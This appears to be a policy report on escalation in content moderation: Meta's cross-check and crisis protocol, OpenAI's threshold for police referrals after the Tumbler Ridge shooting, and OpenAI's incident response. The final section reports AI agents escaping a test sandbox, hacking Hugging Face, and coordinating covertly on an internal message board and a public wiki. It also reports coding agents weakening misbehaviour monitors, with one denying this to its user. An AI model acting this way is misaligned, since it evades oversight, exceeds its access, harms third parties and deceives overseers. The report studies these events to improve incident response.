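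A listed user's post could go through five reviews. If the first review found a violation, the post went to a regional team, then to a specialist team that could order its removal, then perhaps to a wider group that included lawyers and communications staff, and in rare cases to the company's leaders. Any reviewer could end the process by clearing the post.

The hand-off calculation applies here as well. Suppose each reviewer is right nine times out of ten. If a post that breaks the rules goes through every level of review, four more people must judge it and any of them could wrongly clear it, so Meta would remove it only 66% of the time. A harmless post on the same path would be removed once in 10,000 times. The design strongly favoured leaving posts up, and Meta told the Board that for these users it preferred wrongly leaving posts up to wrongly removing them, citing "the perception of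 censorship".

Meta aimed to finish the regional team's review in 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity. A final decision took over five days on average, with averages of about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One decision took 222 days. The case that caused the most outrage involved the footballer Neymar, who posted intimate images of another person without consent. An internal review found that the posts got 56 million views before Meta took them down more than a day later. Meta blamed a backlog. It also confirmed to the Board that it had only removed the posts, although the normal penalty was to disable the account.

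The list system lacked a default action, so posts could wait in it indefinitely and missing the target had no consequence. In cross-check's general queue, which was open to any user's post, a post "timed out" if nobody reviewed it within two to four days, and Meta then enforced its original decision.

A default can also do harm. Reviewers in the general queue found that 70% to 80% of the posts they reviewed had broken no rule, so Meta probably removed many harmless posts when they timed out. At those rates, removing posts by default is right only if a bad post does roughly two to four times as much harm as a wrongful removal. In the list system, reviewers cleared anywhere from 30% to 90% of posts, too wide a range for a single default. A default for each severity level would have worked better, with intimate images hidden at once and spam left up.

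Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the Oversight Board's 32 recommendations at least in part, according to Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program*. By mid-2023, Meta reported that it had cleared the backlog for listed users and that 90% of cases created in the first half of that year took 96% less time than those of the previous half-year. The figure excludes the other 10% of cases, which could include the worst delays. Meta also cut a separate list, which automatically blocked certain penalties, by 55%, according to the Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*.

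In its reply to the recommendations, Meta said it already removed some extremely severe posts while they awaited review and would explore a time-out for the list system when volumes surged. It refused to require a second employee's approval before adding someone to a list, because that would take staff away from urgent cases. It also refused to publish how many views rule-breaking posts received while awaiting review, which would have been the best measure of whether the programme still did harm.

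In March 2025, Meta asked the Oversight Board how to extend cross-check to more users. According to *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025), this led to more investment in a system that sends a case to several reviewers and follows the majority. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 97% of the time for both harmful and harmless posts. This is a better design than letting any one reviewer clear a post.

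### The crisis policy protocol

In a war or a riot, reports arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, and rules written for ordinary times can give bad results. In August 2022, following a recommendation from the Oversight Board, Meta announced an internal protocol for such periods. Meta's *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2022) explains that the company needed to move quickly while keeping its response consistent around the world. Once Meta designates a crisis, staff can use extra measures, such as treating a country as a high-risk location and removing any call to bring weapons there.

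The protocol gave Meta a set of responses but no firm trigger for using them. During the British riots, Meta designated the whole United Kingdom a high-risk location on 6 August, a week after the violence began. By then, all three posts in the Oversight Board's case had appeared, including one that gave a time and place for a further gathering. The Board said Meta had acted too late. It noted that the conditions on Meta's list might or might not lead to activation, and asked for some that would each be enough to activate the protocol.

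In June 2025 Meta said it was still assessing whether the Oversight Board's proposal for fixed triggers was feasible, because it wanted to balance speed with principle. It pointed to a separate framework, in use since the summer of 2024, which its operations staff had applied to protests in Türkiye and to the conflict between India and Pakistan over Kashmir. One signal in that framework is a rise in user reports, which happens only after people have seen the posts. A fixed trigger, such as rioting in three cities within two days, would sometimes start the protocol unnecessarily, but staff could reverse that within hours. The Board therefore has the better argument, provided that the emergency measures are mild and temporary.

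Platforms can also choose the wrong emergency measures. The Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025) concerns two posts that relayed speeches by leaders of HTS, the rebel group that overthrew the Assad government in December 2024. Meta removed both within minutes because it listed HTS as a terrorist organisation. A majority of the Board thought civilians needed such information to stay safe, while a minority objected that the speeches contained orders to kill. Meta designated a crisis that December but did not tell reviewers until February to allow official statements by the HTS leader, who was by then Syria's president. It kept this guidance confidential until the Board announced the cases. The Board asked Meta to include a measure in its crisis protocol that relaxes its rules on such organisations, and to say publicly when it uses that measure.

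In March 2026, the Oversight Board decided another case that tested the protocol, involving an AI-fabricated video of an attack on Israel during the June 2025 conflict with Iran. The Board found that the protocol should have let Meta better support fact-checkers, who struggle to review deceptive posts in time (Oversight Board, *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, 2026).

Meta doesn't publish the protocol as a policy, arguing that it only guides staff in using existing measures and doesn't tell users what they may post. The Syrian guidance weakens that argument because it changed what users could post. A checklist from NDI, an American organisation that supports democracy abroad, also advises platforms to define when a crisis ends. Without such a rule, temporary restrictions can stay in place until someone remembers to lift them.

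### Common faults and how they show

When reviewers can't apply an escalation threshold consistently, two shifts handling the same kind of material may escalate at very different rates, or a team may escalate almost nothing for months and then nearly everything after a bad news story. Managers can test a threshold by having ten reviewers judge the same 20 old cases independently. If the reviewers disagree on half of the cases, the wording needs to change, and more training is unlikely to help.

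Legal or communications staff can acquire a veto that no rule gives them. They often know something important, such as a court order that forbids deleting an account, so the decision-maker should consult them. Consultation turns into a veto when nobody dares to act until they reply. Cases then sit under "awaiting comment" past their deadline, cases about advertisers or politicians take longest, and the written record shows a decision but no reason. When the Oversight Board reviewed Meta's cross-check program, it wanted a review path free of business considerations for posts that matter to human rights. Meta replied that it consults its public policy and communications teams, among others, and that no single team determines the outcome. Outsiders can't check that claim, but a company can make it easier to check by giving each consulted team a deadline, recording objections under the objector's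 name and letting the decision-maker overrule them.

The remaining fault is closing cases without telling the people who raised them. Moderators who never hear back conclude that nobody reads their reports, so they escalate fewer cases each month even though the volume of abuse hasn't changed, or they bypass the system and message a friend in another department. If silence raises the share of serious cases lost at each of the four hand-offs from 10% to 20%, only 41% reach the top. A short reply giving the decision and the reason is enough to prevent this, though in a confidential case it may confirm only that someone has decided. The reply also teaches reviewers where the threshold lies.

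## Deciding when to report a user to the police

When a user seems dangerous, staff may consider a law enforcement referral, meaning the company chooses to report the user to the police without a court order. Staff can unlock an account the next morning, but they can't undo a police visit to an innocent family or the consequences of not reporting someone who goes on to kill. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user and decided not to tell the police. About eight months later, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

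### The Tumbler Ridge decisions

OpenAI described its handling of the case in a letter that O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, sent to Canadian ministers on 26 February. An automated system flagged the user's account, and human reviewers then decided whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI banned the account, but it did not refer the user to the police because the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

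According to people familiar with the matter cited in The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated the case. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to contact the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

The user also had a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users who come back had missed. On 10 February 2026 the user killed two relatives at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and died there by suicide. Another 27 people were wounded. OpenAI found the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

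The lawsuits that followed make stronger claims. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) summarises the complaint that British Columbia filed in September. Sharma, a consultant, researched the article with Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and stresses that no court has tested the allegations.

| Question | OpenAI's letter | Unnamed insiders | Lawsuits' allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
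| What did staff think in June 2025? | They did not identify credible and imminent planning | Some of about a dozen saw a possible real threat | Reviewers identified a credible risk |
| Who decided? | "OpenAI", with no person or team named | Leaders, after some staff had urged a report | Leaders, against a recommendation to tell the police |
| How did the user get back in? | The detection system missed a second account | No account of this | OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to someone it had banned for violent misuse |

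In all three versions, OpenAI banned the user and did not call the police. The versions differ on what the staff believed, which affects the remedy. If every reviewer thought the user harmless, OpenAI needed better reviewers or better criteria. If reviewers were worried and leaders overruled them, it needed to look at who makes the decision.

The ban also had drawbacks, because it ended the conversations that had worried staff and alerted the user that OpenAI had noticed. The user's return after the ban was itself a warning sign, and matching the new account to the June file would have given OpenAI a second chance to decide whether to refer the user to the police. Staff who ban a user for violence without making a referral should therefore mark the file so that any new account reopens the case.

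The police knew things that OpenAI did not. Officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, the Journal reported. A referral would have let the police consider the chats alongside that history. It might still not have prevented the attack, and Bruno (2026) warns against assuming that it would have in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*

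### The old threshold and the revised one

A spokeswoman told the Journal that the test in June 2025 was whether the user posed a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. "Credible" means the person intends the harm and could carry it out, and "imminent" means it could happen soon. O'Leary's phrase is narrower because it refers to planning, and a person can be dangerous without planning anything in a chatbot conversation.

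O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. The older criteria evidently relied on those details, though it is unclear from the letter whether staff needed all three. Suppose a user asks about school shootings every night for two weeks, writes with growing anger about classmates, and then says goodbye to the chatbot, without naming a school, a weapon or a date. Reviewers looking for a plan would probably ban this user and close the case. Under the revised criteria, they can consider the whole pattern.

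OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's current procedure. Trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, which rates the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

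OpenAI's standard for referring users to the police still uses the word "imminent", but its meaning must have changed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. The attack came about eight months after that ban, which is longer than "imminent" ordinarily implies. Either the term now covers a danger with no known date, or reviewers would refer the account because they could not rule out an early attack. Both readings are defensible, but reviewers need to know which one applies, or two of them will treat the same user differently.

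The timing of the change is also awkward for OpenAI, because O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months" before the letter, so the company was apparently loosening its criteria before the shooting. Applying the new criteria to recent bans for violence could have brought this account back to a reviewer, but the letter mentions no such check. It would have taken fairly little work, because the company had already done the hard part of finding those users.

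### The dispute over how often to call the police

The disagreement went beyond one user. Mint, an Indian newspaper relaying a later Journal report, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 where staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria for reporting users. Investigators wanted to notify the police far more often than the 15 to 30 or so times a year that was usual at the time. Legal staff argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing the views of the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI also said that police arriving unannounced can distress a young person and their family.

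Two of the cases involved teenagers. OpenAI had reported a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who had role-played a school shooting in detail with ChatGPT, and employees know of no violence by that person since. This is weak evidence that not reporting was the right choice, because even a user with a one-in-ten chance of attacking would probably not attack.

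Legal staff may also have the final say. *Southport Inquiry*, a summary on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told Britain's public inquiry into the Southport murders that experts in the legal team make the judgement calls. The summary gets the month of the Tumbler Ridge shooting wrong, so it may be unreliable. If it is right, one side of the 2025 dispute makes the final decision. A company with this arrangement could let an investigator who disagrees take the case, within hours, to a named executive outside both departments.

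The number of referrals has since risen steeply. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026), a pace of over 800 a year and at least 26 times the old rate. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since the older one came from insiders and the newer one from the company. OpenAI did not break the total down by country or type of threat, or say how many referrals led to arrests. It wrote that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories, one of them about cyberstalking. It has promised to publish a regular safety report from early 2027.

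### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and one in a million, or 1,200 people, is a real threat. A classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. A reviewer then reads every flagged case and keeps 90% of the real threats and 1% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Real threats | Harmless users | Share who are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,200 | About 1.2 billion | 1 in a million |
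| Flagged by the classifier | 1,140 | About 1.2 million | About 1 in 1,050 |
| Kept by the reviewer | 1,026 | About 12,000 | 8% |

The classifier and the reviewer in this example are both very accurate, probably more so than anyone could manage with private conversations about violence. Even so, 12 in 13 of the people still flagged after review are harmless, because there were so many more harmless users than real threats. If only one user in ten million were a real threat, fewer than 1% of the people still flagged would be. No company knows the true rate, so none can be sure how many of its referrals are right.

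Police records can change the estimate of how likely a user is to pose a real threat. Suppose officers check the 13,000 names and find that some have a record, such as a recent threat to a neighbour, that is 20 times more common among people who pose a real threat than among harmless people. For users with such a record, the chance of a real threat rises from 8% to about 63%. This is the best argument for referring users about whom the company is still unsure. But police records also reflect whom the police have chosen to visit, so a harmless person with a history of mental health calls will look more dangerous than one without.

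### What each threshold costs

The company still has to choose which of these cases to report. The next table adds two stricter options to the same example, again with invented figures. A rule that requires a stated target, means and time keeps 20% of the real threats and 0.2% of the harmless users that the reviewer kept. A specialist who looks at the whole pattern keeps 70% of the threats and 5% of the harmless users. The last column compares each row with the one above.

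| What the company reports | Real threats reported | Harmless users reported | Real threats missed | Extra harmless users per extra real threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a stated target, means and time | 205 | 24 | 995 | |
| Cases that worry the specialist | 718 | 600 | 482 | About 1 |
| Everything the reviewer keeps | 1,026 | 12,000 | 174 | 37 |
| Everything the classifier flags | 1,140 | 1.2 million | 60 | Over 10,000 |

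OpenAI's revised criteria resemble a move from the first row to the second. In this example, the change leads to police reports on 513 more real threats and 576 more harmless people, which most people would probably accept. The tradeoff depends on the specialist's skill. If the specialist let through 20% of the harmless users instead of 5%, there would be nearly five extra mistaken reports for each extra real threat found.

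Not every real threat leads to an attack, either. Suppose one in ten of these users would go on to attack somebody and the police would stop half of those attacks. The company would then have to report 20 more real threats to prevent one more attack. For each attack prevented, it would make about 22 mistaken reports when it moves to the second row, 740 when it moves to the third and over 200,000 when it moves to the last. Someone who puts a very high value on preventing a school shooting might still accept 740. It is hard to see how anyone could accept 200,000, which would also make it difficult for police to find the useful reports.

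Several of these thresholds could produce 200 referrals a quarter. If 8% of those referrals were right, they included 16 real threats, and if 54% were right, as in the second row, they included about 109. An outsider can't tell which is the case without knowing what the police found.

Better detection would improve every row. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in early tests, OpenAI's new classifier for child abuse images flagged 48% fewer images and still found just as many abusive ones. Progress on threats will probably be slower, because an abusive image is itself evidence, while assessing a threat requires predicting what someone will do.

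### The people on either side of a mistake

The argument for reporting more users is that a missed attack can't be undone, while the police can apologise for a needless visit. The company may also be the only one to see the warning, since a user can tell a chatbot things they haven't told any friend or teacher.

A mistaken report can put someone in custody for weeks. OpenAI linked to a story about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to Rijo, OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry, and the man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. The report may have saved the child. His lawyer denies guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, OpenAI should change the practice, because a message that looks like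 a plan on its own may turn out to be part of a story when read in context. A referral should include both sides of the exchange and a note of what staff are unsure about.

Police time is limited too. A YouTube executive, Alexander Rawle, told the Southport Inquiry that it would be impractical to report all the hate speech the site removes (LBC, *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*). The inquiry's barrister doubted that the police would not want to know. Rawle is surely right about hate speech as a whole, but little follows from that about the much smaller number of posts that threaten a particular person or place.

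The effect of police reporting on people who want help is the hardest to measure. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many users were angry when OpenAI disclosed that it scans conversations and may report some to the police. Most people who confess violent thoughts never act on them, and a chatbot can encourage them to see a doctor. If fear of the police stops them from writing, they don't get that encouragement and the company gets no warning. Some may switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no reviewer will see the conversation. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many people react in these ways.

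OpenAI treats suicidal users differently for similar reasons. According to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, ChatGPT directs them to professional help and does not contact the police. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may also receive a notice if the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress, and in April OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact. These options suit users who are mainly a danger to themselves, but they work badly when the user is threatening the family, as prosecutors say the Brazilian farmer did.

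### How other companies handle referrals

Far more is public about OpenAI's referrals than about its competitors', largely because leaks, ministers and lawsuits forced the details out. The competitors' published rules are short. Meta's community standards commit it to working with the police when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. Google's policy allows it to give authorities information when it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical harm.

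Neither rule uses the word "imminent", so on paper both allow earlier reports than OpenAI's does. That is weak evidence of what the companies do, because a company can have a broad permission and seldom use it. The clearest difference is that since 2017 Facebook has asked emergency services to check on some users who seem about to kill themselves, a step that OpenAI's policy left out. A proper comparison would require the number of referrals per million users and the share that the police found useful.

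### What the law requires and what it permits

In the United States, federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it. Part of the reason is constitutional, since a company that searches on the government's orders may count as the government's agent, and defendants could then challenge the evidence as the product of an illegal search.

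Federal law imposes no similar duty to report a planned attack. The Stored Communications Act's emergency exception only permits such a report, and OpenAI (2026) uses much the same test in its policy on government requests. OpenAI was therefore allowed, but not required, to report the Tumbler Ridge user if it believed in good faith that lives were in danger.

The act may not cover ChatGPT. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California refused OpenAI's request to keep the attacker's chats secret, as CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. OpenAI had relied partly on the act, but the judge found that it had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. The ruling was about sealing documents, so another court could decide differently after fuller argument. If courts conclude that the act does not cover ChatGPT, AI companies will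 find it harder to cite it as a reason for not calling the police. That conclusion could also raise doubts about whether AI companies have a duty to report child abuse material, because the law that creates the duty takes its definition of a provider from the same body of law.

The European Union goes further in Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, which applies to hosting services, meaning those that store information at a user's request. A host must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of anything that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, even if the crime is only likely to happen. "Suspicion" is a lower bar than "credible and imminent". If several reviewers had urged a report about a user in France, the company would have struggled to argue that nobody suspected anything. It might argue instead that a chatbot isn't a hosting service. That argument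 looks doubtful because ChatGPT stores users' conversations, though legislators wrote the article with hosts of users' posts in mind.

Canada had no specific rule for AI companies in February. After meeting OpenAI that month, Justice Minister Sean Fraser said the government would act if the company didn't change quickly. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wanted one national threshold for reporting a flagged user (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). O'Leary's letter promised direct contacts with Canadian police, which should give reports a shorter route than the one through the FBI to Brazil.

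The government responded with Bill C-34, which was still before Parliament in the autumn. The bill would require chatbot services to reduce the risk of harmful output and to have emergency measures for crises, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains that companies would also have to describe any protocols for reporting serious risks to the police and disclose how often they do so. This would address Bruno's complaint about private thresholds that nobody can examine, but it falls short of what Eby wanted because each company would describe its own threshold.

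The law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* notes that the bill would not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. A company that searches less would have fewer cases to report, so it could seem safer than a competitor that searches thoroughly. Critics, however, fear that companies will monitor and report users too much. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* points to unclear duties combined with penalties of up to 3% of global revenue. Department of Justice Canada's own legal statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect.

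British Columbia's attorney general wants changes to the Criminal Code as well. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, thinks existing offences and the bill would be enough (CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026)). The province's privacy commissioner is investigating how OpenAI used personal information in this case, and OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order to hand over documents (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

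### The lawsuits and the duty to warn

Families filed seven lawsuits in California in April 2026. Witnesses to the shooting filed thirty more in September, and Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). On 21 September, the province and the local school board filed what Sharma counts as the 38th case. They want to recover public spending, including on policing, health care and a new school.

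Their central claim relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision of the California Supreme Court. A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the patient. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person when they determine, or should have determined, that a patient seriously endangers that person.

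In November OpenAI argued that it should not have to meet the standard for psychotherapists (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). There are good reasons to agree. A therapist knows a few dozen patients and is trained to assess them, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. The victim in *Tarasoff* was also easy to identify. If every flagged conversation created a legal risk, companies would protect themselves by reporting cases in the third row of the table above, or even the fourth.

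The plaintiffs' best reply is that their claim covers only a conversation that OpenAI's own staff had read. By the insiders' account, some of those staff thought the police should know. The province also argues that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and referring threats and did it carelessly. This claim doesn't depend on treating ChatGPT as a therapist, but Sharma notes that it would require proof that the authorities or the public relied on OpenAI's promise. If it succeeded, it could also discourage companies from promising to look for threats, unless lawmakers required them to look.

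The court is due to unseal the chats on 8 December, with weapons instructions and some names removed (Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). Readers can then judge whether the June 2025 conversations showed a credible threat, but unlike the staff, they will know that a shooting followed. A fairer test would mix this transcript with those of a hundred other users banned for violent content, remove the names, and ask independent reviewers which users they would have reported.

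## Responding when an AI system itself misbehaves

A company has to be able to stop its own model when the model does damage, because banning a user or calling the police won't help. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test.

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble almost eight weeks before the company worked out what had happened. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises reviewing the models' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their review covers only 26 June to 13 July, so it leaves out the first row.

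### Eight weeks of warning signs

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and cases of forbidden internet access | No wider response followed |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were misusing an internal server | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
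| 5 July | The server had failed, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control | Opened a security incident, took the server offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Leaders of the response did not know about the message board or what it meant | Restarted the hacking tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Nothing, while the agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
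| 19 July | An alert flagged odd activity on OpenAI's own systems | Investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 and 21 July | Credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced | Told Hugging Face, then the public |

The team that saw the signs in late May needed a rule for what counts as an incident. The incident plan in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May, already listed employee reports as one way to detect a safety incident, so staff had somewhere to send a concern. But they apparently had no rule that made it an incident when agents contacted each other without permission or reached the internet from an offline test.

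Acting in May would probably have achieved more than acting at any later point. The model that did most of the damage was in training that spring, and OpenAI found that forbidden messages between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to that model. Stopping the run might have kept the model from learning to send such messages, whereas stopping a test in late June would have ended only that test.

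*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed senior executives months before the break-in, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could launch on time. The reporters saw the messages, but the claim that no extra precautions followed comes from the employees, who are anonymous. A clearer trigger would not have helped here, because people with authority heard the concern and put the schedule first. When executives refuse like this, employees have reason to go to the board, which at OpenAI means its Safety and Security Committee.

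The monitoring worked on 27 June. Responders traced the alert to the right test and found that its agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff could then understandably decide to let the test run, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack something and an alarm can look like normal test activity.

Each test therefore needs a written list of what the agents may touch, and a rule that staff stop the test once the agents go beyond it. Stopping loses some computing time, but staff can restart the test the next morning. If the on-call staff had needed a manager's signature to continue, rather than a reason to stop, they would probably have paused the test two weeks before the break-in. Pausing then would not have been enough by itself, because agents had gained control of the server the day before.

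The responders on 5 July did the security work well. They removed the exposed credentials, closed the route the agents had used, and told the server software's maker about the flaw the next day. But they treated the server as the only problem, although the models that had broken into it were a problem too. The people leading the response did not know about the message board, although other responders had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. A single case file for the server would have shown them all three findings. A rule that an alignment researcher must join any incident caused by a model would also have given someone the job of asking why the agents did this and whether they would try again.

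The tests restarted on 7 July, and by the early hours of 8 July agents had found another way to the internet. Someone who didn't depend on the test results should have been responsible for the restart, and should have approved it only after hearing what caused the first failure. That person could have allowed a single test for two days under close watch, which would have mattered because OpenAI's monitors for misbehaving models did not run on these tests.

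Hugging Face found the break-in at its company before OpenAI did, and OpenAI's next useful alert came six days after the break-in had ended. OpenAI's question on 17 July was sensible for a customer, but nobody seems to have been responsible for asking whether the attacker could be one of OpenAI's own models, which were taking a hacking test at the time. Asking that on 17 July might have saved two days, during which the agents were still attacking OpenAI's own network.

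The company then linked the two incidents within about a day and told the public the day after. It took longer to be sure that it had stopped everything. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work using the family of models involved, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The right to stop a model is less useful if nobody has a complete list of where it is running.

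The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, which also mattered because the person with the most context is least likely to be at work then.

### Who can stop a run, and how fast

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The company may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a customer's support ticket, a regulator or a journalist. Staff then decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, grade its severity and notify the right teams. Response teams look for the cause, limit the damage and work out whether the company has to tell anyone outside. Some laws set deadlines for doing so. OpenAI says it "may" then hold a review to record the lessons.

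A separate plan covers cybersecurity incidents, and the Hugging Face break-in fell under both plans. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security. An employee choosing between the two plans may pick the one that matches their own department, and the responders on 5 July appear to have handled a safety problem as a security one.

OpenAI plans to centralise its response and add a misalignment protocol to the safety plan. The protocol will set triggers tied to severity levels, including attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and attempts to get past another organisation's security. People at OpenAI had seen examples of at least the first two by the end of June. The protocol will also name the teams that must join each response and specify who may pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify the people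 affected and approve a restart. These include the decisions that went wrong in June and July. OpenAI has not said which role will make each decision, so outsiders can't yet judge the arrangement.

OpenAI's monitors check a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Under the most specific new rule, OpenAI expects safety, security and research staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

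This reverses the position of the staff on call in June, who could let the test run unless they saw a reason to stop it. It will cause some needless pauses. Suppose a company gets 100 such alerts a year, one of them real, and staff clear 90 of the false ones in time. They then pause ten runs, nine of them needlessly. The rule is worth having if a missed incident does more than nine times as much harm as a needless pause. That condition is easily met for a test that staff can restart the next day. The Hugging Face incident did OpenAI far more harm, including a pause in its largest planned training run.

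The rule doesn't make clear whether "false" includes alerts that are accurate but harmless. The alert of 27 June correctly reported what the agents were doing, but the staff judged that it didn't matter. If they can clear such alerts as false, the same staff could reach the same decision within 30 minutes. They will also be under pressure to clear alerts quickly, because every pause annoys a colleague. The later review of closed cases should therefore include the alerts they cleared.

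OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses anything. In July, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running their first commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines. Pausing them after an hour would have been soon enough then, but a faster model would leave less time.

OpenAI is also working on a system that automatically ends a test if nobody responds to the alert. This would be the kind of default action that Meta's cross-check lists lacked. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown automatic in severe cases, without waiting for a person.

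### Evidence that the new rules work

Little is public about how the rules perform, and most of it comes from the company. OpenAI claims in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from the investigation, so catching this incident is an easier test than catching a new one. An early alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in but did not prevent it.

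OpenAI has paused access to a model at least once after it misbehaved, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company had given the model, which was built for long tasks, to a limited number of staff. The model failed in new ways that tests run before the release to staff had not caught, and OpenAI used the failures to build new tests. The decision to pause may have been easier because the people using the model could see the failures themselves.

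According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), two of OpenAI's agents weakened the systems that monitor AI for misbehavior while doing ordinary engineering work in October, and one of them denied it when its user asked. Neither case got the top severity level, P0, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically.

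That grade looks too low. An agent that turns off monitoring also turns off the alerts that the 30-minute rule depends on, so the next incident could happen without anyone being paged. A low grade would be reasonable if it were based on damage done, since nobody outside the company was harmed. The grade looks even odder beside another case. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that a group of agents shared a spreadsheet with one another through a public file-hosting site, and that OpenAI now treats this type of event as a P0.

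OpenAI has since told the automatic reviewer that checks its internal coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a written case for how it monitors each type of work, and to end any work that doesn't meet this requirement. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that the company is still assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. If they do, a monitor that the agents can reach is a weak safeguard, and OpenAI will have to put the controls out of their reach.

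### The German wiki

While one group of agents was leaving notes on an internal server, others were posting publicly on DseWiki, a German site for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). From May 2026, agents left roughly 17,000 posts there, sharing ways to complete technical tasks and get around restrictions. A moderator began deleting the pages in June, and the agents made copies elsewhere on the site.

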